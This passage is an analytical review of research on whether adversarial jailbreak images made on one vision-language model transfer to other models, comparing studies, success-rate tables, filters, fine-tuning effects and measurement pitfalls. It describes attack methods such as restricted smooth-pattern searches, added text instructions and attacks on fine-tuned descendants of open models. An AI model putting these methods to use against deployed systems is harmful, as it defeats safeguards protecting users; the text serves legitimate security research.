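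Filters can also change how image and text attacks compare. One type flags prompts to which a language model assigns low probability. Rando and colleagues found that adding text suffixes lowered the probability Chameleon assigned to prompts, while prompts with jailbreak images received higher probability than prompts with ordinary pictures. Such a filter would tend to catch the suffixes and miss the images. Text attacks might then appear to transfer worse than image attacks to a filtered product, even if the underlying model were more vulnerable to text.

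None of these studies separates the effect of refusals from the effect of filters in a current commercial model. A developer could do so by reporting how often transferred jailbreak images succeed with the filters on and off, for example in the system card, which describes a model's safety tests. The model's safety training would still be in place with the filters off, so the developer would also need to test a version from before that training.

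## The view that the attack fits its source model too closely

The attacker's search, as well as the models' projectors, encoders and safety training, could cause transfer to fail. Two VLMs may well share weaknesses, but a search that uses only one of them does not favour shared weaknesses over quirks of that model, and it can stop at the first image that works. Researchers call this overfitting, as they do when a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. If this view is right, restricting the search to better kinds of image should increase transfer from the same source model to the same targets.

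### Counting the possible images

Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that their search had too many degrees of freedom. They compare the number of possible jailbreak images with the number of possible text suffixes. A suffix of 20 tokens, each from a vocabulary of at most 160,000, allows

160,000²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁰⁴

possibilities. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, each with 256 levels, which allows

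256^786,432 ≈ 10^1,900,000

There are so many possible images that a great number could jailbreak any given model, and the search would soon find one. Requiring the image to work on seven more models would rule out many candidates but still leave more than enough. That would explain why jailbreaking an ensemble of eight models took no longer than jailbreaking one. Schaeffer and colleagues liken this to Stanislav Fort's (2023) finding that one alteration can push many pictures towards many different chosen labels at once. They conclude that adding source models probably can't constrain the search enough, and that attackers may need to restrict the image itself.

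The conjecture explains the speed of the attacks well but is less convincing about transfer. Suppose one image in 10^100,000 jailbreaks the source model, and only one in 10^1,000 of those also jailbreaks the target. About 10^1,799,000 images would work on both models, but the search would still almost certainly miss them. Transfer depends on the share of successful images that also work elsewhere, and the total number of images doesn't determine that share.

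Attacks on image classifiers often transfer, even though many classifiers take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which allow about 10^360,000 possibilities. Attacks also transferred among the ten classifiers that Gupta and colleagues used, which took pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Pictures of that size still allow about 10^7,400 possibilities.

Attackers usually limit how far each pixel may change, but this still leaves vastly more possible images than suffixes. If each color value in a 224×224 image may move by at most 8 levels in either direction, it has 17 options, which gives about 10^185,000 possible images.

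A smaller space of possible inputs doesn't guarantee transfer either. Chameleon's image tokens can represent far fewer images than there are arrangements of pixels, yet jailbreak images made on it still failed on other models. Text jailbreaks also often depend too heavily on the model they were optimised for, according to Lin's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*.

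Gupta's soft prompts are the clearest evidence that the number of adjustable values can't by itself explain whether an attack transfers. Each prompt consisted of 80 trained vectors, or about 328,000 adjustable numbers for a model with vectors of length 4,096. Having so many could explain why the prompts failed on unrelated language models, but not why soft prompts transferred between close copies of one model.

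A more useful version of the conjecture is that an unrestricted search may tend to find images that depend on details of the source model before it finds any that would also work on other models.

### Sharp and flat solutions

One way to describe fragility is by the shape of the loss. A slight change to the image or the model raises the loss steeply at a sharp solution but leaves it low at a flat one.

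Suppose that an image has a single adjustable value x, and that the loss on the source model is

L(x) = ½k(x − a)²

The best value is a, and k measures how sharp the solution is. Let the target model have a loss of the same shape, but with its best value shifted by d. An image optimised on the source has x = a, so its loss on the target is

½kd²

Suppose a model complies when the loss is below 0.3, and d is 0.1. A flat solution with k = 2 and a sharp solution with k = 200 both have zero loss on the source. On the target, the flat solution has a loss of 0.01 and succeeds, while the sharp one has a loss of 1 and fails. If the models differ more, so that d is 1, the flat solution also has a loss of 1 and fails.

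Research on image classifiers supports both parts of this example. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) reports experiments in which flatter solutions transferred better, but notes that no theory yet explained the connection. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) later derived an upper limit on how badly an attack can do on new models. The limit depends on how well the attack does on the source models, how sharp the solution is, how much the source and target models differ, and two smaller technical terms. Flatness therefore helps only if the models don't differ too much. Because the result is an upper limit, it doesn't prove that a sharp solution must fail.

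### A diagnosis on LLaVA

Lin, Paren and colleagues (*FORCE*, 2025) examined this explanation for jailbreak images on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA v1.5. They optimised images to make the model begin its answer with a short phrase of agreement, then perturbed either the image or the model and measured how the loss changed.

The solutions were sharp. Shifting the pixel values by 0.03 in the direction that hurts the attack most raised the loss from almost zero to above 0.28, which was enough to undo the attack. Changing the model's weights by only 0.0002 could also undo it.

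The weight test is meant to imitate transfer to another model, but only loosely does so. LLaVA and a VLM built on a different language model don't have matching weights, so no series of small adjustments turns one into the other. The test more closely resembles a developer training the same VLM a little further.

Lin and colleagues next looked for the source of this fragility inside the model. At a given layer, they took the vectors for a jailbreak image and gradually mixed in the vectors for an ordinary picture:

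mixed vectors = (1 − μ) × jailbreak vectors + μ × ordinary vectors

At layer 31, near the end of the language backbone, the attack still worked when μ was 0.4. At layer 11, it needed more than 90% of the jailbreak vectors, and a μ of 0.3 raised the loss above 1.2. InstructBLIP showed the same pattern. Lin and colleagues infer that the attack depends on features specific to the source model, especially in the early layers.

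That inference goes further than the measurements support. A disturbance in an early layer passes through many more layers before it reaches the answer, so early layers might look fragile for almost any behaviour. The inference also seems to conflict with Gupta and colleagues' results on classifiers. Attacks on vectors at the first layer occasionally transferred somewhat, unlike those at deeper layers, perhaps because the classifiers had not yet diverged much at that layer. Classifiers that share an architecture are very different from VLMs, but these results show that early layers aren't always the most model-specific part of a network.

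Every mixture of two jailbreak images in the late layers still jailbroke LLaVA. Mixtures in the early layers failed, even though each image worked by itself. Different jailbreak images therefore seem to produce separate early states that lead to a similar late state, as one would expect if the search can exploit many unrelated quirks of one model.

The last part of the diagnosis is that the attack comes to depend on fine detail. Any picture can be split into frequency bands, with broad shapes and gradual shading in the low bands and pixel-level texture in the high ones. Lin and colleagues removed one band at a time at several stages of the optimisation. When the attack first began to work, it relied mostly on the low bands, as models do with natural pictures. As the optimisation continued, the attack relied increasingly on the high bands, and by the end removing a single one could defeat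 it.

In a separate test, they let the search change only the coarser half or only the finer half of the image's detail. The coarse version had the lower loss at first but stalled at 0.36, while the fine version reached 0.08. Fine texture is evidently an easier way to control LLaVA. The earlier attack had failed at a loss of 0.28, lower than the coarse version reached, so an image with no fine detail might in principle transfer more easily but be too weak to work even on its source model.

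### What correcting the problem achieved

The FORCE attack favours images whose effect survives small disturbances, and reduces their reliance on fine detail. Lin and colleagues made images on LLaVA v1.5 and compared them with images from an ordinary search. Their algorithm works on one request at a time, which is less demanding than making universal images, as Schaeffer's group did. They tested one image for each of 100 harmful requests, and also allowed up to 100 images per request, with the following success rates.

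| Target model | Ordinary, one image | FORCE, one image | Ordinary, up to 100 | FORCE, up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral (7B) | 26% | 26% | 61% | 69% |
| InstructBLIP (7B) | 53% | 55% | 84% | 92% |
| Idefics3 (8B) | 36% | 42% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 1% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
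| GPT-5 | 0% | 2% | 1% | 2% |

The ordinary attack already scored 61% on LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, but Lin and colleagues give no success rate for unaltered pictures, so this score doesn't necessarily contradict Schaeffer and colleagues' findings. If a model often complies without an attack, scores will be high whatever image it receives, especially over 100 tries. Other researchers found that LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, when not attacked, gave harmful answers to between 21% and 80% of requests, depending on the collection of requests. The 26% that both attacks scored with one image could therefore include no transfer.

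The comparison between the two attacks is more reliable, because both were tested on the same target with the same number of tries. Across eight targets and three collections of requests, with up to 100 images, FORCE scored higher in 22 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other two. The correction seems to help, though usually by only a few percentage points.

It is less clear that the diagnosis explains the improvement. Lin and colleagues also tried varying the picture during the search, a technique from attacks on classifiers, and scored 65% on LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, 92% on InstructBLIP, 62% on Idefics3 and 9% on Qwen2.5-VL, at most 4 points below FORCE on each. Optimising on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together gave no consistent gain, which is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' results.

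They also compared FORCE with text suffixes made on the language model Mistral. The suffixes did better on LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, at 74%, which is unsurprising because that VLM is built on Mistral. On Idefics3, the suffixes scored 34%, well below FORCE's 64%, but on Llama 3.2 Vision they scored 13% to FORCE's 2%. Neither kind of attack did better on every target, and without baselines, these results can't show that image attacks now transfer as well as text attacks.

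Lin and colleagues acknowledge that FORCE is not a practical attack on commercial models. They attribute this to the use of image tokens, which is also why they class Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL as early-fusion models. But both models pass the output of a separate vision encoder to a language model, so they are not early-fusion in the way Chameleon is. Stronger safety training or a greater difference from LLaVA would explain their low scores at least as well.

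### A stronger counterexample

The best evidence for the overfitting view comes from *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their attack, UltraBreak, restricts the search to smooth patterns that still work when moved, resized or rotated, and rewards answers with the right meaning rather than one exact wording. They made a single image on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL and used it for every request and target model.

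UltraBreak also adds instructions to the user's text, so the image isn't responsible for the whole effect. Cui and colleagues also tested the attack without the image, and with an image optimised without the restrictions. These are the success rates on AdvBench.

| Target model | No attack | Added text, no image | Unrestricted image | UltraBreak image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 27.7% | 71.9% |
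| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V (9B) | 2.1% | 2.1% | 9.4% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral (7B) | 21.4% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 92.9% |

The result for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, the highest in the table, is almost entirely due to the text. On the other three models, the image made a large difference. Even an ordinary picture can weaken a model's refusals, so a test with the same text and an unaltered picture would have been useful. But the unrestricted image is a reasonable substitute, and UltraBreak beat it by 20 to 44 points on those three models.

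Two of the three belong to the same broad family as the source, though Cui and colleagues point out that their developers trained them separately. GLM-4.1V comes from a different developer, as does Kimi-VL, whose rate rose from 4.4% without an attack to 30.4% with one. Transfer also appeared under a second scoring method, which rates from 0 to 1 how specific and convincing an answer is. Qwen-VL-Chat's score rose from 0.02 to 0.55 and GLM-4.1V's from 0.02 to 0.19.

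Older attacks failed to transfer in the same tests. One that optimises an image and a text suffix together succeeded on 70% of requests to Qwen2-VL, its source model, but averaged 5.2% on the other models, slightly below the 6.0% average with no attack. So the targets were not unusually easy to jailbreak by transfer. Cui and colleagues didn't test the Prismatic models, so nobody knows whether UltraBreak would have succeeded in the experiments where Schaeffer's images failed.

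On a second collection, SafeBench, the average rose from 40.6% without an attack to 71.1% with one. The gain looks smaller partly because the models already answered many of the requests.

Results on commercial models were much weaker. Cui and colleagues used a milder set of requests for these tests, and milder added text for the first three models.

| Commercial model | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
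| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Judging by the percentages, each model was probably tested on about 50 requests, so GPT-5's increase would be a single extra answer. The rises on the three smaller models are larger, but Cui and colleagues don't report how the added text performed on those models without the image, so the text could account for some or all of those rises.

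They suspect that the source model was too small. Among open models, transfer generally improved when they used a 7-billion-parameter source instead of a 2-billion-parameter one, and fell as the target grew from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They expect that larger source models would let the attack reach larger targets, but they lacked the computing power to test this. The larger targets may also have had better safety training.

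### Whether sharpness is the cause

The loss is flatter around FORCE's images than around ordinary attack images, and they transfer slightly better, but the method changes several properties at once. On Idefics3, the part that acts on the early layers raised success from 53 to 55 of 100 requests. The part that reduces fine detail raised it to 59, and both together raised it to 64. Reliance on fine texture could make the loss sharp and also harm transfer directly, for instance because another model resizes the picture differently. In that case, sharpness would accompany the failure without causing it.

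Lin and colleagues added random noise to finished FORCE images before showing them to Idefics3. The attack's success rate stayed between 62% and 68%, even when the noise was as strong as the largest change the attack could make to a pixel. This fits the idea that FORCE finds robust images, but they report no such test for images from ordinary attacks. If those survived the noise equally well, sensitivity to small changes could hardly explain why they transfer worse.

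UltraBreak's results make a simple link between sharpness and poor transfer harder to defend. Cui and colleagues found that restricting the image improved transfer but made the loss more irregular, with many separate low points. Scoring answers more flexibly smoothed it again. With the restrictions but exact-wording scoring, the attack succeeded 51.5% of the time on Qwen-VL-Chat and 17.3% on GLM-4.1V. With flexible scoring but no restrictions, those rates were only 27.7% and 9.4%. On these two models, the restrictions helped transfer more than the smoothing did, even though they made the loss rougher.

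The two groups use similar words for different things. Lin and colleagues measured how steeply the loss rises around a finished image. Cui and colleagues mapped a much wider area, largely to see how easily a search could move through it. A rough landscape can contain flat solutions that are hard to reach, so Cui and colleagues' results don't rule out a role for local sharpness. Neither group reports a direct test, which could involve making many images with the same ordinary search, measuring the sharpness around each one, and checking whether those in flatter regions work better on a new model.

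### How this view relates to the projector

In the one-dimensional example, the loss on the target was ½kd². The overfitting view concerns k, which an attacker can reduce by finding a flatter solution, while the projector view concerns d, the difference between the models. Making either one small enough would allow transfer, so evidence for one view need not count against the other. The same image could rely on quirks of its source model and also lose its effect in a second model's projector.

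Cui and colleagues' images suggest how the two descriptions might fit together. Those from the unrestricted search had no visible structure, while the restricted ones contained patterns that look like text. They argue that many VLMs learn to read and to recognise shapes, so such patterns may act as cues that different models process in similar ways. If so, the restricted image works a little like the altered dog that a model takes for a teapot, because its meaning stays the same when the projector changes. The restrictions would then help by moving the image towards content that models already share, and the loss of unusual vectors at the projector would still explain why unrestricted images fail to transfer.

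The strong forms of the two views conflict. If transfer required the models' image vectors to align, UltraBreak should not have worked on GLM-4.1V or Kimi-VL unless those models happened to align with Qwen2-VL, which nobody has measured. If poor optimisation were the whole problem, differences between models should matter little once an attacker has a good method. But UltraBreak's results ranged from 72% on Qwen-VL-Chat to almost no effect on GPT-5, although safety training and filters may account for some of that range.

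Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that VLMs may be more robust to transferred attacks than language models or image classifiers are. But if attacks failed to transfer mainly because of how the image was searched for, those failures are weak evidence that a model would resist a better attack. Qwen2.5-VL gave harmful answers to 2.3% of requests with the unrestricted image and 35.8% with the restricted one, although neither its weights nor the source model had changed.

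## What small differences in training data and procedure do to transfer

Two VLMs from different developers differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why a jailbreak fails to transfer between them. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also tested nine models from the Prismatic suite that differ only in their training. All nine started with the same CLIP encoder, the same 7-billion-parameter Vicuna language model, and a projector with the same random starting values.

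One of the nine models, the reference, was trained in one stage with a single pass through LLaVA's 665,000 main examples. Three others had extra training data, four trained for longer, and one went through a captioning stage first.

### More data and longer training

The extra data came from two collections of questions and instructions about pictures, LVIS-Instruct-4V and LRV-Instruct. One model received the first, another the second, and a third both. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image on the reference model and tried it on these three. The three models' scores for answers that were both harmful and useful rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the reference model.

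This is well beyond the roughly 10 points by which scores vary by chance, so the attack did transfer. But the loss on the attacker's chosen responses fell only slightly. The image seems to have made the models more willing to give harmful answers in general, without making those particular responses much more likely.

The next test used the models trained for 1.25, 1.5, 2 or 3 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of one. The image worked best on the 1.25- and 1.5-epoch models and less well on those trained longer. The 3-epoch model scored about 40%, against roughly 30% without an attack, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that continued training changes a model's representations in a way that undermines transfer.

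They describe the longer-trained models as later checkpoints, or saved copies, of the source model. But the files that Karamcheti and colleagues published suggest these models were trained in separate runs from the same starting point. The 1.5-epoch model has its own training log, which is 1.52 megabytes, and the one-epoch log is 1.01 megabytes, so the longer log appears to cover all 1.5 epochs, not just the last half-epoch.

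If so, the models began to diverge before the extra training started. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, falls gradually to almost zero by the end of a run. After one epoch, it is almost zero in a one-epoch run but still about three quarters of its peak in a three-epoch run. The models may therefore be less alike than two checkpoints from a single run would be.

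Training a VLM for one pass over a larger collection also takes more steps, and extra steps alone reduce transfer. The drop from 87.5% to between 40% and 60% in the data experiment could therefore come from the content of the new data, the extra steps, or both.

To isolate the effect of the data's content, researchers could replace some of the original examples with new ones and keep the number of training steps the same. They would also need a comparison model trained on the original examples in a different order, because any change to the data also changes the sequence of weight updates.

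### The captioning stage

The last of these tests used the two-stage model. The image made on the reference model did not transfer to it at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the captioning stage, which trains only the projector, in effect gives the projector a different starting point for the main training. They take the result as a strong sign that how the encoder's output enters the language model is critical to transfer.

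The number of extra steps cannot explain the failure. Karamcheti and colleagues processed 256 examples per step in the captioning stage and 128 in the main stage, which gives

captioning stage: 558,000 / 256 ≈ 2,180 steps

main stage: 665,000 / 128 ≈ 5,195 steps

The 1.5-epoch model had about 2,600 extra steps, more than the captioning stage added, yet the image still partly transferred to it.

The captioning steps were much larger, though. Their peak learning rate was 0.001, or 50 times the main stage's 0.00002. With the training method used here, AdamW, the learning rate largely determines how far a weight moves at each step. The learning rate averages about half its peak over a run, so a rough limit on how far one projector weight can travel is

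captioning stage: ½ × 2,180 × 0.001 ≈ 1.09

main stage: ½ × 5,195 × 0.00002 ≈ 0.05

The maximum distance the projector could move during the captioning stage was about 21 times that for one epoch of main training, and 7 times that for three epochs. The actual distances are smaller because successive steps partly cancel, but the captioning stage may still have changed the projector more than any other difference among the nine models did.

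### Whether the projector itself is responsible

The two-stage result supports the projector view, but the finished models differ in more than their projectors. During the main stage, each language model trained together with its own projector and adapted to that projector's output vectors, so the two language models probably diverged too. The two-stage model was also trained on 558,000 captions that were not in the reference model's training data.

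A different training trajectory could therefore explain the failure equally well. Perhaps jailbreak images stop transferring between any two VLMs once their weights differ enough, regardless of which component changed. The projector would then matter here only because its weights changed so much during the captioning stage.

Two experiments would help to decide. In the first, researchers would repeat one-stage training and change only the projector's random starting values. If the image failed on the new model, a different starting point would be enough to stop transfer, even without captions or a high learning rate. In the second, they would keep the projector fixed and train the language model until it had changed by a comparable amount. If the image still worked, the projector would matter in a way that the size of the change alone does not explain.

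It would also help to repeat the original test, which used only one pair of models and an image made on the one-stage model. The Prismatic suite includes a matching pair of 13-billion-parameter models that could be used for this.

### Attacking several close relatives

Schaeffer and colleagues then optimised images on one, two or eight of these models and tested them on a model they had left out. Transfer improved with more source models. Images optimised on eight models worked almost as well on the left-out model as jailbreaks do on the models they were optimised on. The two-stage model was again the exception, and even images optimised on the other eight did not transfer to it.

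Groups of eight VLMs that were more varied had produced no transfer, so the number of source models evidently matters less than how closely they resemble the target.

Even among close relatives, a larger group may help partly because it usually includes a model closer to the target. For example, the group of eight used against the 3-epoch model contained the 2-epoch model, and the group used against the model trained with LVIS-Instruct-4V contained one trained on both extra collections. Comparing each group with its closest member alone would show how much the other members contribute.

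The two-stage model had no similarly close match among the source models. All eight had skipped the captioning stage, so the search did not select for images that would still work on a model trained with it. Including another two-stage model among the sources might have changed the result.

When the two-stage model was one of the eight source models, the search found an image that jailbroke it and the seven one-stage models. So some images work with both kinds of projector, but the difference between projectors makes them hard to find without access to both kinds of model.

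### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations lead to different expectations for these tests.

| Explanation | Added data | Longer training | Captioning stage | Eight close relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different encoders | Full transfer | Full transfer | Full transfer | Little left to gain |
| Safety training in the target | Similar for all three targets | Little change | Similar to the other targets | No clear prediction |
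| Different projectors | Partial transfer | Gradual decline | Little or no transfer | Helps if the projectors are alike |
| Too close a fit to the source | Partial transfer | Gradual decline | No specific prediction | Helps |
| Observed result | Partial transfer | Gradual decline | No transfer | Strong transfer, except to the two-stage model |

The encoder explanation fits these results worst, because all nine models have identical, frozen encoders. Differences between encoders therefore cannot have caused any of these failures, though they could still contribute to failures between models whose encoders differ.

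Safety training also explains little of the difference in transfer. All nine models use the same Vicuna backbone, and Karamcheti and colleagues say that the 40,000 text conversations with ChatGPT were the only safety data in the VLM training. The models should therefore refuse in similar ways. Some complied more often than others without an attack, but they were not easier to jailbreak. The 3-epoch model started at about 30% and rose only 10 points under attack, while the models with extra data started near 15% and rose at least 25 points.

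The projector and overfitting views both fit the first two results. Overfitting better explains the results for groups of models, because an image that has to work on eight slightly different models cannot depend on the exact weights of one. In the earlier example of sharp and flat solutions, using a group would favour flatter solutions, and the captioning stage would move the target model too far away for even those to work. But only the projector view gives a reason to expect that this stage, rather than two more epochs of training, would reduce transfer the most.

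### What "highly similar" means

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that jailbreak images transfer between "highly similar" VLMs, but acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of the term. Without one, the conclusion could become circular if models are counted as similar because an image transferred between them.

A useful measure of similarity between models would have to be computable before anyone tried an attack, and it would have to place the two-stage model further from the reference model than the 3-epoch model is. Ordinary performance is unlikely to do this, since one-stage and two-stage models score almost equally well. The distance between weights is a reasonable candidate because the nine models have the same architecture, so their weights correspond one to one. It would be of little use for most other pairs of VLMs.

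The cosine similarity of internal vectors is a more widely applicable measure. Gupta and colleagues found that it was high among fine-tuned copies of a language model, and that soft prompts transferred between those copies. The weights of these nine models are public, so researchers could calculate the similarity and check whether it predicts the scores.

### From a public model to its fine-tuned descendants

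Closely related VLMs are common outside the laboratory because companies often fine-tune an open model, training it further on their own examples, and keep the new weights private. An attacker who knows which open model a company started with can optimise a jailbreak image on the public version.

In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL on 3,927 examples meant to improve their safety, varying which parts of each model they trained. They then attacked the fine-tuned models with two kinds of jailbreak image made on the original models. One kind came from an ordinary search, and the other from their own attack, SEA, which favours images that still work after small changes to the encoder and also adds an instruction to the user's text. The table gives the success rates on AdvBench.

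| Parts fine-tuned | Ordinary image, 2B | Ordinary image, 7B | SEA, 2B | SEA, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 94.8% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Language model | 52.2% | 43.1% | 98.9% | 93.1% |
| Language model and projector | 46.7% | 46.3% | 99.2% | 92.6% |
| Language model and encoder | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.7% | 89.2% |
| All three | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 86.5% |

Ordinary images kept about half of their success as long as the encoder stayed frozen. Fine-tuning the projector as well made little difference, which seems to count against the projector view. But this projector was already trained and was fine-tuned on fewer than 4,000 examples, so it may have barely changed. The Prismatic captioning stage, by contrast, trained a projector from random values at a high learning rate.

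Fine-tuning the encoder stopped ordinary jailbreak images from working at all. This could not have caused the failures among the Prismatic models, because their encoders never changed. Both sets of results fit a broader version of the projector view, in which an image stops working once changes to the encoder or the projector have sufficiently altered the vectors that reach the language model.

SEA's high success rates call for some caution because Wang and colleagues count a success only if the answer includes the attacker's chosen opening words and no stock refusal, and the instruction that SEA adds to the request asks for those words. The instruction alone succeeded at most 8.9% of the time on the fine-tuned models, so the image clearly contributes. But without the instruction, SEA's rate on the fully fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model fell from 86.5% to 17.7%.

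A test without any added instruction gives a better idea of the image's own effect. The same model continued passages chosen to provoke abusive language, and a classifier flagged 15.1% of its continuations without an attack, 8.2% with the least restricted ordinary image, and 58.2% with the SEA image. Ordinary images therefore fail on this model under a different measure too, while the SEA image has a strong effect, at least on abusive language.

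### Fine-tuning for ordinary purposes

Most companies fine-tune a model to make it more useful rather than to make it refuse more often. Wang and colleagues imitated this by training only the language model of the larger Qwen2-VL on about 205,000 general examples. Even without an attack, the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse rose from 0.4% to 45.4%. For a company releasing such a model, this may be a more immediate problem than jailbreak images transferred from other models.

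The same ordinary image made the model produce the attacker's chosen words 43.1% of the time after safety training, but only 13.7% of the time after general training. If the model's refusals were the main obstacle, the rate should have been lower after safety training. The general dataset was about 50 times as large, so the amount of retraining is a more likely cause, although the new data may also have taught the model to begin its answers differently.

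The image still had some effect, since the model failed to refuse 75.8% of requests with it, compared with 45.4% without an attack. Wang and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the general loss of safety. That loss cannot explain the 30-point increase, but an unaltered picture might have caused part of it, and the comparison does not include one.

### What this means for products built on open models

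A company cannot assume that keeping its weights private protects a product built on a public model. It also cannot rely on fine-tuning the encoder, which stopped ordinary jailbreak images but not those made with SEA, and which reduced general performance in Karamcheti and colleagues' models. Before release, it can optimise jailbreak images on the public model and test them on the product.

It is uncertain how often such attacks would work on real products. Wang and colleagues used one model family and fine-tuned all the target models themselves, and they note that companies may train on millions of examples. Their images also transferred poorly to GPT-4o and even to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family.

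Other upgrades offer less protection, at least against a different kind of attack. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) reports tests on web agents, which use a VLM to read and click on websites. The altered images made an agent select the attacker's item, such as a product in a shop, so the attack had no refusal to overcome. Images made on Phi-3 Vision succeeded 88.3% of the time on its successor, Phi-3.5 Vision. Across six pairs of closely related models, the rates ranged from 81.2% to 93.5%.

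Between model families, the rates were only 4.5% to 23.8%, though the images still made the attacker's intended action more likely on every target. The related pairs largely share encoders, image preprocessing and much of their training history, so the results do not show which of these similarities matters most. They do show that images made on an old version of a model may still work on a new one.

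## How the measure of success changes the answer

Researchers who test similar attacks can reach opposite conclusions about transfer because they count success differently. The clearest case is a dispute between Schaeffer's group and Niu, Ren and colleagues, whose 2024 paper, *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, claims that their jailbreak images work on VLMs they were not made for.

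Niu and colleagues made two images, optimising each on three versions of MiniGPT-4, an open VLM, using 25 harmful requests. They then tested each image with 100 other requests on four different VLMs. They reported the average success rate and a combined rate, which apparently counts a request as a success if either image worked.

| Target model | Average of the two images | Two images combined | Direct harmful answers, combined |
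|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 42% | 59% | 59% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 30% | 59% | 25% |
| InstructBLIP | 19% | 33% | 6% |
| LLaVA | 21% | 28% | 28% |

The headline figures are the combined ones. The last column is lower for two of the models because Niu and colleagues accept three types of success. The first is a direct harmful answer. The second partly addresses the request and partly describes harmful content in the image. The third only repeats or rephrases the request, and Schaeffer's group would give it little or no credit because it is useless.

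### The dispute over these results

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the disagreement but say they are not sure which is right. Some of their criticisms are stronger than others.

Schaeffer and colleagues say that Niu's group counted as a success any answer that did not begin with a stock refusal phrase, so even nonsense would pass. Niu's group describes a stricter rule, under which irrelevant answers count as failures. Schaeffer and colleagues complain elsewhere that some papers misreport their methods in ways that can be seen only in the code, but they do not say whether this is one of those cases. It is therefore unclear which rule produced the published figures.

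They also say that Niu's images started out as pictures of harmful objects, such as a grenade. This could inflate the results, because a model that only described the object might get credit for a partial answer. But Niu and colleagues seem to have used such photographs only in a separate experiment, and describe a plain grey starting image for the type of attack they transferred. It is therefore unclear why 17% of InstructBLIP's combined results were answers that partly described harmful image content, since a plain grey starting image has no obvious harmful content to describe.

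The most serious criticism is that Niu and colleagues don't report how often the models comply with harmful requests without an attack. In one of their examples of transfer, LLaVA invented a financial scandal when asked for a fake news article about a political candidate. Schaeffer and colleagues sent LLaVA the same request with no image, and it invented a very similar scandal. One request is not enough to estimate how often LLaVA complies without an attack, but it does show that a harmful answer is not in itself evidence that the image caused it.

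Schaeffer and colleagues add that LLaVA's success rate of about 25% is roughly what they saw from their own VLMs without an attack. The comparison is loose because Niu's figure is the share of requests that succeeded, whereas Schaeffer's group averaged ratings. A model whose every answer was rated 2 out of 5 would score 25% on their rescaled measure without fully complying with any request.

Niu's paper does not address the criticism, which came five months after the paper appeared in February 2024. Its results for LLaVA and InstructBLIP are weak evidence of transfer even on a generous reading. The 42% average on mPLUG-Owl2 is harder to dismiss, because all of those answers were direct. It could reflect real transfer, or the model could often comply even without the jailbreak image. Running the same 100 requests with no image and with a plain grey one would do much to show which.

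### When a small rise means nothing

Even with a baseline, a small difference may be due to chance. Suppose a target VLM complies with 25% of requests without an attack and 30% with a jailbreak image, and that the researchers used 104 requests, the number that Schaeffer and colleagues kept for testing from AdvBench. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

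√( 0.25 × 0.75 / 104 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 104 ) ≈ 0.062

or about 6 percentage points. The 5-point rise is smaller than that. Researchers would need about 640 requests in each condition before such a rise reached two standard errors, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously.

Researchers can learn more from a small sample by comparing the model's answers to each request with and without the image. A net gain of five requests could mean that the image turned five refusals into compliance and changed nothing else. It could also mean that 20 requests switched to compliance and 15 switched back, as one would expect if the model's answers varied at random.

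Sampling noise also affects Niu and colleagues' conclusion that adding source models improves transfer. An image made on the two Vicuna-based versions of MiniGPT-4 succeeded on 49%, 24%, 34% and 23% of requests to the four targets, compared with 55%, 25%, 41% and 24% after they added the Llama 2 version. With 100 requests, each gain has a standard error of 6 or 7 points, and none is much larger than that. The average over two images made on all three versions was lower than the two-model result on every target. These figures therefore do not contradict Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that larger groups of varied source models did not help.

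### A hundred tries

A model that almost always refuses will still comply occasionally if someone asks often enough. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then

P(at least one success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Even without an attack, a model that complies by chance 1% of the time (p = 0.01) will comply at least once in 100 tries (K = 100) with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

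Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, observed this on a text-only model, Llama 2 Chat. In their main comparison, the model complied with none of 50 unaltered harmful requests. They then sent each unaltered request 100 times and counted it as a success if the answer selected from the 100 passed. The success rate rose to 100% when they checked only for refusal phrases and to 50% when another language model judged the answers. If every request were equally likely to succeed, a 0.7% chance per try would be enough to produce the 50% rate.

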